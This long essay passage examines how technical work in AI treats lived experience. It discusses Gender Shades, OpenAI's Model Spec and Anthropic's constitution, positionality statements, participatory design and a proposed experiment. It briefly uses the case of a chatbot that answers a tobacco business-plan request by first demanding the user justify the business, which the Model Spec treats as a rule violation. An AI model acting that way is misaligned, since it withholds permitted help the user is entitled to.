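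Cleaning data isn't wrong in itself. A rule that deletes every resting heart rate outside the range from 40 to 110 beats a minute will delete a rate of 720, which somebody entered by typing an extra zero after 72. It will also delete a correct reading of 118 from a patient with an overactive thyroid. The rule is perfectly repeatable, but to tell a mistake from an unusual patient, someone has to know something about thyroids or look at the original record.

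Deleting people from the data can also make a model look better without improving it. Suppose a model predicts correctly for 882 of 980 ordinary patients and none of 20 unusual ones. Its accuracy is 88.2 per cent across all 1,000 patients, but 90 per cent if the unusual patients are missing from the test data too.

Raman and colleagues object to simplification in computer science only when it leaves out details that matter for the purpose, which here was to predict risk for everyone insured. They say that disabled people, queer people and ethnic minorities are among the most likely to be left out. They don't test this, but anyone with the deleted records and some information about the patients could count how many belonged to these groups. That count would be a better argument for changing the assignment than the students' discomfort, although without the discomfort perhaps nobody would have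 thought to count.

The stories are limited evidence about AI research in general, because the three students found one another partly through their unhappiness with the field, and the teachers don't get to reply. But one detail matches what Widder heard. Senior researchers warned the students that others might see them as "merely" the "ethics person" and underrate their technical skills. The students also worried about seeming naive if they asked whether some technologies should be built, much as the virtual reality developer had worried about seeming too intense.

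### What numbers can do

When Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at MIT, some face-detection software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. If she had complained, the manufacturer could have replied that nobody else had. She and Gebru instead tested three companies' programs for classifying a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from six African and European countries. *Gender Shades* (2018) reported that one program misclassified 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men. An overall accuracy figure can hide a gap like this, just as the bug-repair tool's score could hide its failures for people who use screen readers.

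Buolamwini and Gebru didn't need the companies' permission to run the test, and anyone with the photographs could repeat it. They treated all three programs alike, so customers could compare them. Readers could accept the result without trusting Buolamwini or sharing her experience, so witnesses could use it before Congress. This matters most for people whom others tend to disbelieve. Standard forms can help them too. Widder himself cites research by Michael Madaio and colleagues, who found that AI workers saw raising fairness problems as a risk to their careers, and that a checklist could make it easier to speak up. A worker can say that the form requires an answer, and so avoid becoming the person who always complains.

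Widder warns that when AI ethics gains its standing from model cards and similar tools, it pushes lived experience aside "in equal and opposite measure". His interviews don't measure either effect, and *Gender Shades* suggests that technical evidence and lived experience can gain standing together. Buolamwini's experience led to the research question, and her figures made it harder to dismiss other dark-skinned women who say that a camera can't detect their faces.

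The stronger part of his warning concerns complaints that no test covers. One of his participants described a street vendor who sold juice at a busy meeting place and lost his living when people started using delivery apps. She said the discussion of AI ethics she had taken part in had no place for him. The app might recommend restaurants with perfect accuracy to customers of every skin colour, and its model card would report this correctly. Likewise, the city team's pavement model could have measured every pavement to the centimetre, which would have made the fines easier to issue. An organisation that considers only what its tests can measure will miss the vendor, so people will have to tell it about him.

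### Rules written for a model

Companies that make chatbots have to justify moral judgements to the public as well as to their staff, because people ask chatbots moral questions. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company explains why it writes rules instead of leaving a very capable model to work out what is right. It says that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there are objective criteria for success, but that in many other situations "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and intelligence alone isn't enough to determine which trade-offs to make.

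This resembles the division that Widder's participants drew between objective engineering and subjective ethics, but OpenAI draws the opposite practical conclusion. Because moral questions lack an agreed test, it thinks people need to put more effort into writing down and arguing about their answers. Its argument depends only on people disagreeing. They could disagree about a moral question even if it has a correct answer, as people once did about whether the Earth moves.

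OpenAI also wants its rules to be repeatable, so that one reader can write a reply to a realistic request and another can recognise whether it follows the rule. For example, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company if someone asks for one. Two readers would probably agree that a reply breaks the rules if it begins by asking the person to justify the business. Their agreement doesn't show that the rule is right, and a doctor who treats lung cancer might think the reply should begin with that question. OpenAI accepts this distinction between agreeing on how a rule applies and the rule being right, which the engineer with the model card had missed. It wants people to apply the rules in the same way and expects them to keep disputing what the rules should be.

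The rules mostly reflect the judgement of OpenAI's staff. Anyone there can propose a change, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company also collects comments from the public. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people and admits these didn't yet reflect a broad range of perspectives.

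OpenAI says that it leaves many choices to users because otherwise it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", but it still makes some moral judgements for them. Users can't turn off certain rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, and in the October 2025 version OpenAI (2025) describes harmful requests as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. Letting users decide the rest is also a moral position, one that favours individual freedom. OpenAI states this position openly, so people who disagree know what to argue against. It also lists keeping its own "license to operate" among its three main goals, so readers can see that it has a stake in the result.

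*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the rules of the February 2025 version. The rule is a default, so a user can override it by explicitly asking the model to argue for one side. OpenAI has also promised not to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity through its own background instructions in ChatGPT.

Under the February 2025 rule, the model should describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly, keep to the evidence, and say when a view lacks support or violates well-established human rights or ethical norms. Someone has to decide which views are significant and which norms are well established. If a user asks whether it is wrong to eat beef, people in Texas and in a Hindu village in India might list different views worth mentioning, and the chatbot's answer won't show whose list it used. The Model Spec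 explains part of that choice, and the rest depends on the people whose ratings trained the model.

Anthropic has justified its rules for Claude in two ways. The constitution it published in 2023 was a list of principles drawn partly from outside sources, including the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but the company still chose which sources to use. The version it published in January 2026 is a long essay addressed mainly to Claude. It contains a few fixed prohibitions, but otherwise Anthropic explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement. The company says that it may be wrong about ethics and doesn't commit to one ethical theory. The document also names the people who wrote most of it. On divisive political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to be objective in the sense of impartial, treating all sides as fairly as people expect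 a judge or civil servant to.

Outsiders can check whether a model follows OpenAI's detailed rules more easily, by pointing to a reply and the rule it breaks. Poor judgement is harder to show, though Anthropic's longer explanations give critics more reasoning to examine. Both companies decide whom to consult and what to change, and the public can object to a rule but can't vote on it.

OpenAI has also published tests that measure how closely its models follow the Model Spec, and reports that newer models do better. A perfect score would mean that the model always did what OpenAI's staff had decided it should do, so the doctor who objected to the tobacco plan would still have to raise the objection with the staff.

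## What can technical workers do differently, and does it help?

A doctor who objects to the tobacco plan can write to OpenAI, but people who build and test systems can do more. Researchers have suggested that they could describe their own position, say what their measurements don't cover, let the people a system affects help design or test it, and work out with those people what a general principle requires in their town. These suggestions follow fairly naturally from situated knowledge, but few people have tested whether any of them leads to better systems.

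### Saying who you are

In a positionality statement, researchers describe the parts of their background and beliefs that may have affected their work. The argument that should appeal most to engineers treats the researcher as an instrument. An anthropologist's notes record only a small part of what happened, and the anthropologist chose which part. *Positionality statements in science* (Karhulahti, 2024) argues that readers need to know about the anthropologist for much the same reason that they need to know which materials a biologist used. A scientist from elsewhere who analyses medical interviews from South Korea may miss signals that are obvious to Korean colleagues, and notice things that they take for granted. If the scientist writes this down before starting, a Korean colleague can check it as a guess about where the errors will be. Wonkhe's *Positionality statements are relevant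 for all research* extends the argument to statistics, because someone has to choose the samples and categories.

Software researchers rarely write positionality statements. De Sousa, de Souza Santos and Gama (2024), in *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, searched 131 papers on diversity in software engineering, where they would most expect to find them. None of the papers contained the word "positionality" or "reflexivity". One had an explicit statement under another name, and four mentioned the authors' positions indirectly. The researchers also wrote to 285 of the papers' authors, but only 21 replied. One obstacle they found is that journals often hide authors' names from reviewers, and a statement can reveal who the authors are. Another is that software engineers think of their field as objective.

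Two of these papers show what makes a statement useful. In one, the authors said their team included Black women with long experience of research on Black women in computing, but didn't discuss how this closeness might bias them. The other paper, which shares an author with the first, has a similar statement but adds that the team kept all the variation in its interviews with Black women, including experiences unlike the team's own. Someone with access to the interviews could check that.

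The engineer who tested the hospital's dictation software could write that he recorded colleagues from his own office, all from the south of England, and that nobody on his team had worked on a ward. The nurse from Glasgow would then know at once what to try. If he wrote instead that he is a white man with a degree, she would learn very little about the test.

Many published statements are more like the first version. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) reviewed 88 papers. According to de Sousa and colleagues, only 23 per cent of them had a statement, and most of these gave the authors' identities without discussing how they might have affected the research. Subramani (2026), in *Complicity or accountability?*, writes that privileged scholars in global health can seem to have dealt with their advantages by listing them, so that saying "I am complicit" comes to imply "I am now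 innocent". The project's funding and authorship stay as they were. Gani and Khan (2024), in *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality*, worry that confessing privilege can reinforce the hierarchy it describes.

The sociologist Jukka Savolainen, who comes from the opposite political direction, thinks these statements are really meant to signal loyalty to "social justice" ideology and that they add political bias to research. He and Subramani are both complaining about statements that display the author's virtue, and neither complaint is a strong argument against a sentence about where the recordings came from.

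Disclosure also burdens some people more than others. In Ménard, Lukate and colleagues (2026), *Thinking through the micro-politics of disclosure/exposure while researching race and gender*, eight social scientists report that students from marginalised groups often feel more pressure to disclose. The social scientists are asked, for example, whether a student has to write that they are transgender. Researchers who aren't white can face distrust whether or not they belong to the group they study, because readers suspect insiders of bias and may still think outsiders aren't neutral enough. In a survey reported in *Psychedelic researchers’ own experiences of psychedelic substances*, 51 per cent of the researchers supported openness about their own drug use, but only 41 per cent thought it feasible in public.

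Authors can protect themselves and still write a statement. The one in *Who Puts the "Social" in "Social Computing"?* (2024) says that "at least one" of the authors is neurodivergent, meaning that their mind works differently from most people's, as in autism, and adds that nobody should have to disclose this. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* suggests that statements needn't include identities at all. Karhulahti thinks journals should encourage statements where they suit the method but never require them.

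The best evidence on how readers respond to a disclosure is an experiment in *When research is me-search* (Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer, 2021). In it, 314 people in Germany read a research proposal by an invented Dr Lohr on how colleagues treat queer employees. A random half read that Dr Lohr was homosexual and affected by the research, and the rest read that Dr Lohr was neither. The first group trusted Dr Lohr slightly more, 4.92 against 4.66 on a six-point scale.

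The increase came from readers who already had favourable attitudes to LGBTQ issues. Among less favourable readers, the disclosure made no clear difference. This group wasn't very hostile, since the researchers' mark for "less favourable" was 3.9 out of 6, still above the middle of the scale. From this and a second experiment, Altenmüller and colleagues conclude that a personal connection lowers trust among people with unfavourable attitudes to the topic, and that the effect extends to their opinion of the whole field.

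Dr Lohr's method was the same in both versions, and there were no results yet, so the readers used the disclosure to decide whose side Dr Lohr was on. A reviewer who dislikes a topic might do the same. But every participant read some disclosure, so we can't tell from this experiment what happens when a researcher leaves it out. None of these studies compares research done with and without a statement, so we can't tell from them whether writing one makes a researcher more careful.

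### Saying what the numbers can't show

Widder ends his study of AI ethics work by proposing "humble technical practices." A person who reports a measurement would also say what that kind of measurement can't show and direct readers to people who know about those things. Widder distinguishes this from the limitations section in most technical papers, which deals with possible flaws from within the paper's own way of thinking.

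Suppose a hospital clinic has a program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, and the clinic books a second patient into each of those slots. When the program is wrong, two people arrive at once and one has to wait. An analyst tests whether the program treats patients who need an interpreter fairly. Among patients who did turn up, it had wrongly expected 40 of 400 English speakers to stay away, which is 10 per cent, and 11 of the 100 who needed an interpreter, which is 11 per cent. An ordinary limitations section might read:

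> We tested the program at one clinic over six months. Only 100 of the patients needed an interpreter, so the true gap between the groups could be as large as 8 percentage points. Some records may give the wrong language.

A humble version might read:

> We counted how often the program was wrong about people who came. This doesn't show how a mistake affects them, why other people stay away, or whether the clinic should double-book anyone. The interpreters and receptionists see what happens in the waiting room, and we haven't asked them. We ask that you talk to them before using our figures to decide.

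The analyst could deal with everything in the first note by collecting more and cleaner data of the same kind. A year's records from ten clinics would narrow the uncertainty, but they wouldn't show what the receptionists could explain in a minute. An English speaker who waits forty minutes is annoyed but still sees the doctor. A patient who needs an interpreter goes home after the same wait, because the clinic books interpreters for half an hour and the interpreter has left for another job. The program's error rate is nearly the same for both groups, but its errors do far more harm to patients who need interpreters.

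Once the analyst knows this, they can easily count the lost appointments. They can use the note to decide what to count next, so it doesn't have to mark a permanent boundary between numbers and experience. But a larger sample won't settle whether to double-book anyone, because the clinic has to weigh shorter waiting lists against some people's wasted journeys.

A good limitations section could include all of this, and some already include a warning that a measure may miss what matters. The humble version differs mainly in directing readers to people they should talk to. But if every report ended with advice to consult affected communities, managers would learn to skip it, and analysts might feel, like Subramani's confessing scholars, that writing it had fulfilled their duty. The analyst in my example could have talked to the receptionists before writing anything.

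A company could also misuse the idea to dismiss a bad result. The makers of the face-analysis programs that failed on darker-skinned women might have replied that no number captures a person's whole experience with a product. That is true, but it would not have justified ignoring an error rate of 34.7 per cent. An analyst who writes a note on the limits of an analysis should therefore also say which conclusions the numbers do support.

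Widder presents this as a proposal and doesn't report anyone trying it. He expects that until the practice is routine, readers will find anything more than a gesture towards other kinds of knowledge nonsensical. He thinks it may be easier in talks and conversations than in print. Nobody yet knows whether a manager who reads the second note is more likely to walk over to reception.

### Letting affected people design and test

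The interpreters could decide what to test as well as answer the analyst's questions. Widder points to a toolkit for this that Peaks Krafft and colleagues published in 2021. It includes a flowchart and a questionnaire for people singled out by surveillance technology and the advocates who work with them. Krafft and colleagues describe their aim as "defiance rather than compliance". Residents who hear that the council is buying cameras that read number plates might use such a questionnaire to ask how long the council will keep the records and who can search them. The residents would choose the questions and could publish what they learned, whereas a company that audits itself can choose its own questions and keep the answers private.

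Widder's account doesn't mention a system that changed because of the toolkit. The residents of Flint, who sampled their own tap water, are a better example of a successful audit, although they were auditing pipes. Laboratories helped them, and they could compare their results with a legal limit for lead. Residents who question a council about cameras may have neither advantage, and officials can decline to answer.

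*Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* describes a project in which affected people had a say from the beginning. Activists in many places keep records of feminicide, the killing of women and girls because of their gender, and the researchers designed datasets and models with them to support this work. They repeatedly collected and labelled new examples where the model was weak, and they questioned the concepts behind the labels, including whom these covered. A news report might say that a woman fell from a balcony and mention only in its last line that the police are questioning her husband. The activists already had experience deciding whether a report like that belongs in the records. They could also tell whether a tool saved them time, because they had done the job without it. This is stronger evidence than a workshop can give, but it comes from people who wanted the system,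 so it doesn't show how participation works when those affected would prefer that nobody built it.

Goda Klumbytė, Hannah Piehl and Claude Draude work with designers instead. Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023), in *Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design*, report on a series of workshops in 2021 in which participants designed imaginary machine-learning systems and learned one feminist concept a day. The participants did roughly the following:

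- For situated knowledge, they examined their own position and their profession's habits, and asked which communities they felt answerable to.
- For figuration, the use of a character or image to think with, as Haraway used the cyborg, they looked at the cultural ideas built into their systems.
- For diffraction, a term borrowed from the way waves overlap, they traced how their system and the institutions around it would affect each other.
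- For critical fabulation, a way of writing about people whom the records leave out, they told stories about the system from several points of view.

*Explaining the ghosts* (Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude, 2023) describes an exercise in which practitioners of human-computer interaction drew a map of PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. They marked what the program builds up, disrupts or interferes with. A fairness test might check whether PredPol's predictions are equally accurate in rich and poor districts. A map can also draw attention to a feedback loop, in which more patrols in a district lead to more arrests there, and those arrests may then lead the program to send more patrols.

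The organisers report that participants reflected on their own accountability and that discussions moved from fairness towards justice, but they had designed the workshops to encourage this. The systems were imaginary, so there was no change in performance to measure, and the organisers don't follow the participants back to their jobs. In *Towards Feminist Intersectional XAI* (Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude, 2023), they leave open whether anyone could turn such an approach into definite methods, whether a company that needs a profit would adopt it, and whether it remains tied to its origins in the Global North.

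The usual objection to participation is that participants often have no power. Widder cites research by Mona Sloane and colleagues on projects that ask people to take part but give them no say in the terms and no lasting role, and often don't pay them. Suppose the hospital signs a five-year contract for its dictation software and then invites the porters to a meeting about it. They can describe their problems, but the contract is already signed. If the meeting had taken place a month earlier, with a rule against signing until the software understood the porters, it could have changed what the hospital bought. Suchman's supervisor was in a similar position, since she helped design a prototype while her employer considered closing her department.

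Published accounts don't reliably show how common this is, because the researchers usually write them. *A Systematic Review and Thematic Analysis of Community-Collaborative Approaches to Computing Research* (2022) acknowledges that community partners may well describe the same projects differently, and that its authors have taken part in such projects only as researchers.

Giving participants power doesn't settle everything either. The people affected may disagree, and Táíwò would ask who decides which of them to invite. A residents' group with a veto over cameras might use it to move the cameras to the next street, where fewer people have time for meetings.

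### Working out principles locally

Many governments and companies have agreed that AI should respect privacy, fairness and transparency. Mager, Eitenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Situated ethics*, argue that people in different places give these words different meanings, and that anyone who writes policy or designs a system should work out the meaning with the people concerned.

*Narratives of Digital Ethics* (Wendehorst, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2024), from a project led by the Austrian Academy of Sciences, reports on more than 75 interviews with experts around the world and three workshops in 2023. A group from 11 academies of sciences on six continents helped analyse the material. The researchers had expected people in different regions to emphasise different values. Instead they found that values such as justice, dignity and privacy were remarkably consistent, but that people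 told different stories about what threatens these values and who should protect them.

The researchers sorted the stories into five broad types: "Coloniality", "Beneficiary", "GDPR", "Harmony-Opportunity" and "Silicon Valley". The first three names are fairly easy to interpret. "Coloniality" suggests a story in which powerful countries and companies exploit the rest, "Beneficiary" one in which technology helps people who need it, and "GDPR", named after the European Union's data protection law, one in which the law protects the individual. The types don't correspond neatly to places, and when the researchers looked closely at India and the European Union, they found much more variety within each place.

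Privacy shows why it can matter whose situation designers have in mind. Imagine a health service that sends test results to patients' phones. Its designers, thinking of hackers and advertisers, encrypt the messages and ask for consent, as the law requires. But in one town many women share a phone with their husbands, and a husband sees the message about his wife's pregnancy test before she does. The women and the designers both value privacy, but they worry about different people seeing the messages. A nurse in the town could have suggested a message that says only "please call the clinic".

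Letting a community decide what a principle means locally can also go badly. Suppose the town's council, all of them husbands, decides that privacy there means privacy for the household, and that a wife's results are her husband's business. The women would be better off with a rule made by people who had never seen the town. Common standards are most useful to people whose local institutions don't protect them, and those institutions can use "our culture is different" as an excuse to reject the standards.

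Mager and colleagues anticipate this. They want local co-design to stay committed to universal human rights, so that nobody can excuse abuse and discrimination "in the name of cultural values". This answers the council, but it makes situated ethics depend on a minimum standard that no town may renegotiate. People will disagree about what belongs in that standard, and consulting the locals can't settle the disagreement, since the question is when to overrule them. Haraway's rejection of relativism fits this position well, because it is a reason to say who wrote the standard and let people criticise it, without letting each council choose its own.

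It also matters who counts as local. Wendehorst and colleagues interviewed experts, and an expert on digital policy may know as little about sharing a phone as the designers did. *Governing AI through interaction*, which draws six case studies from fifty interviews in Russia, describes how companies first turn high-level principles into their own practices and plans. If companies do the local interpreting, a "situated" rule may only be one that suits them.

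The project's interviews are good evidence that people tell different stories about shared values. Wendehorst and colleagues say they can't tell whether the stories cause the differences between countries or only reflect them. They don't report any case where a local process changed a system's design, or whether such a change served people better.

### An experiment that could tell

All four proposals assume that decisions would improve if people took personal and local knowledge more seriously. Widder's interviews suggest that technical teams undervalue such knowledge, but, as with the grey hands, other explanations, such as cost, are possible. An experiment could rule these out by presenting the same concern to different teams in different forms, as Altenmüller and colleagues did with one sentence about Dr Lohr.

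A company that receives complaints about its products could do this with real ones:

1. Staff write each complaint in two forms that contain the same facts. The personal form might say: "I'm a nurse from Glasgow. I read it 200 words and it got 120 right." The statistical form would say: "In a test with one speaker from Glasgow, the software transcribed 60 per cent of 200 words correctly."
2. A computer assigns each review team one of the forms at random.
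3. The researchers record whether the team investigates, how many hours it spends and whether it changes the product.
4. People who don't know which form the team read test the product again with speakers from Glasgow.

The statistical and personal forms have to report the same facts because a statistic usually contains more information than a story. If the statistical form described forty speakers and the personal form described one, teams would be right to take the statistical form more seriously, and the experiment would show only that they respond to the amount of evidence. A third group of teams could get both the large test and the nurse's account, to see whether the account adds anything.

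Some of the complaints should also be mistaken, for example because the speaker's microphone was broken. Otherwise a team that believed every complaint would score best. Suppose teams that read personal accounts act on 60 per cent of the real faults and 50 per cent of the false alarms, while teams that read statistics act on 50 per cent and 10 per cent. The first group acts on more complaints, but the second is much better at telling real faults from false alarms. If personal accounts led teams to miss more real faults and did not reduce the number of false alarms they acted on, that would strongly support Widder.

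The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 30 per cent of teams acted on the personal form and 50 per cent on the statistical one, the researchers would need about 93 teams for each form to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few companies could assign 186 teams to a study. To reduce that number, each team could review several complaints, some in each form, but it might then guess the purpose of the study.

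Similar experiments could test three of the four proposals more directly. The researchers could add a humble note to a random half of the test reports and count how many managers contact the people it names. They could do the same with a positionality statement and see whether reviewers find more real errors or only change how much they trust the author. For situated ethics, a health service already planning to introduce its messages in forty towns could randomly assign twenty to get the standard version and twenty to work out the wording with patients first, with both groups meeting the same legal minimum. A year later, the researchers could privately ask women in all forty towns whether anyone else had seen their results.

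An experiment on complaints starts only after someone has complained, so it would miss any problems the virtual reality developer kept to herself to avoid causing trouble. To find out how much goes unreported, the company could invite half of its teams, again chosen at random, to anonymously report problems from their own experience, then compare how many real faults each half raised.
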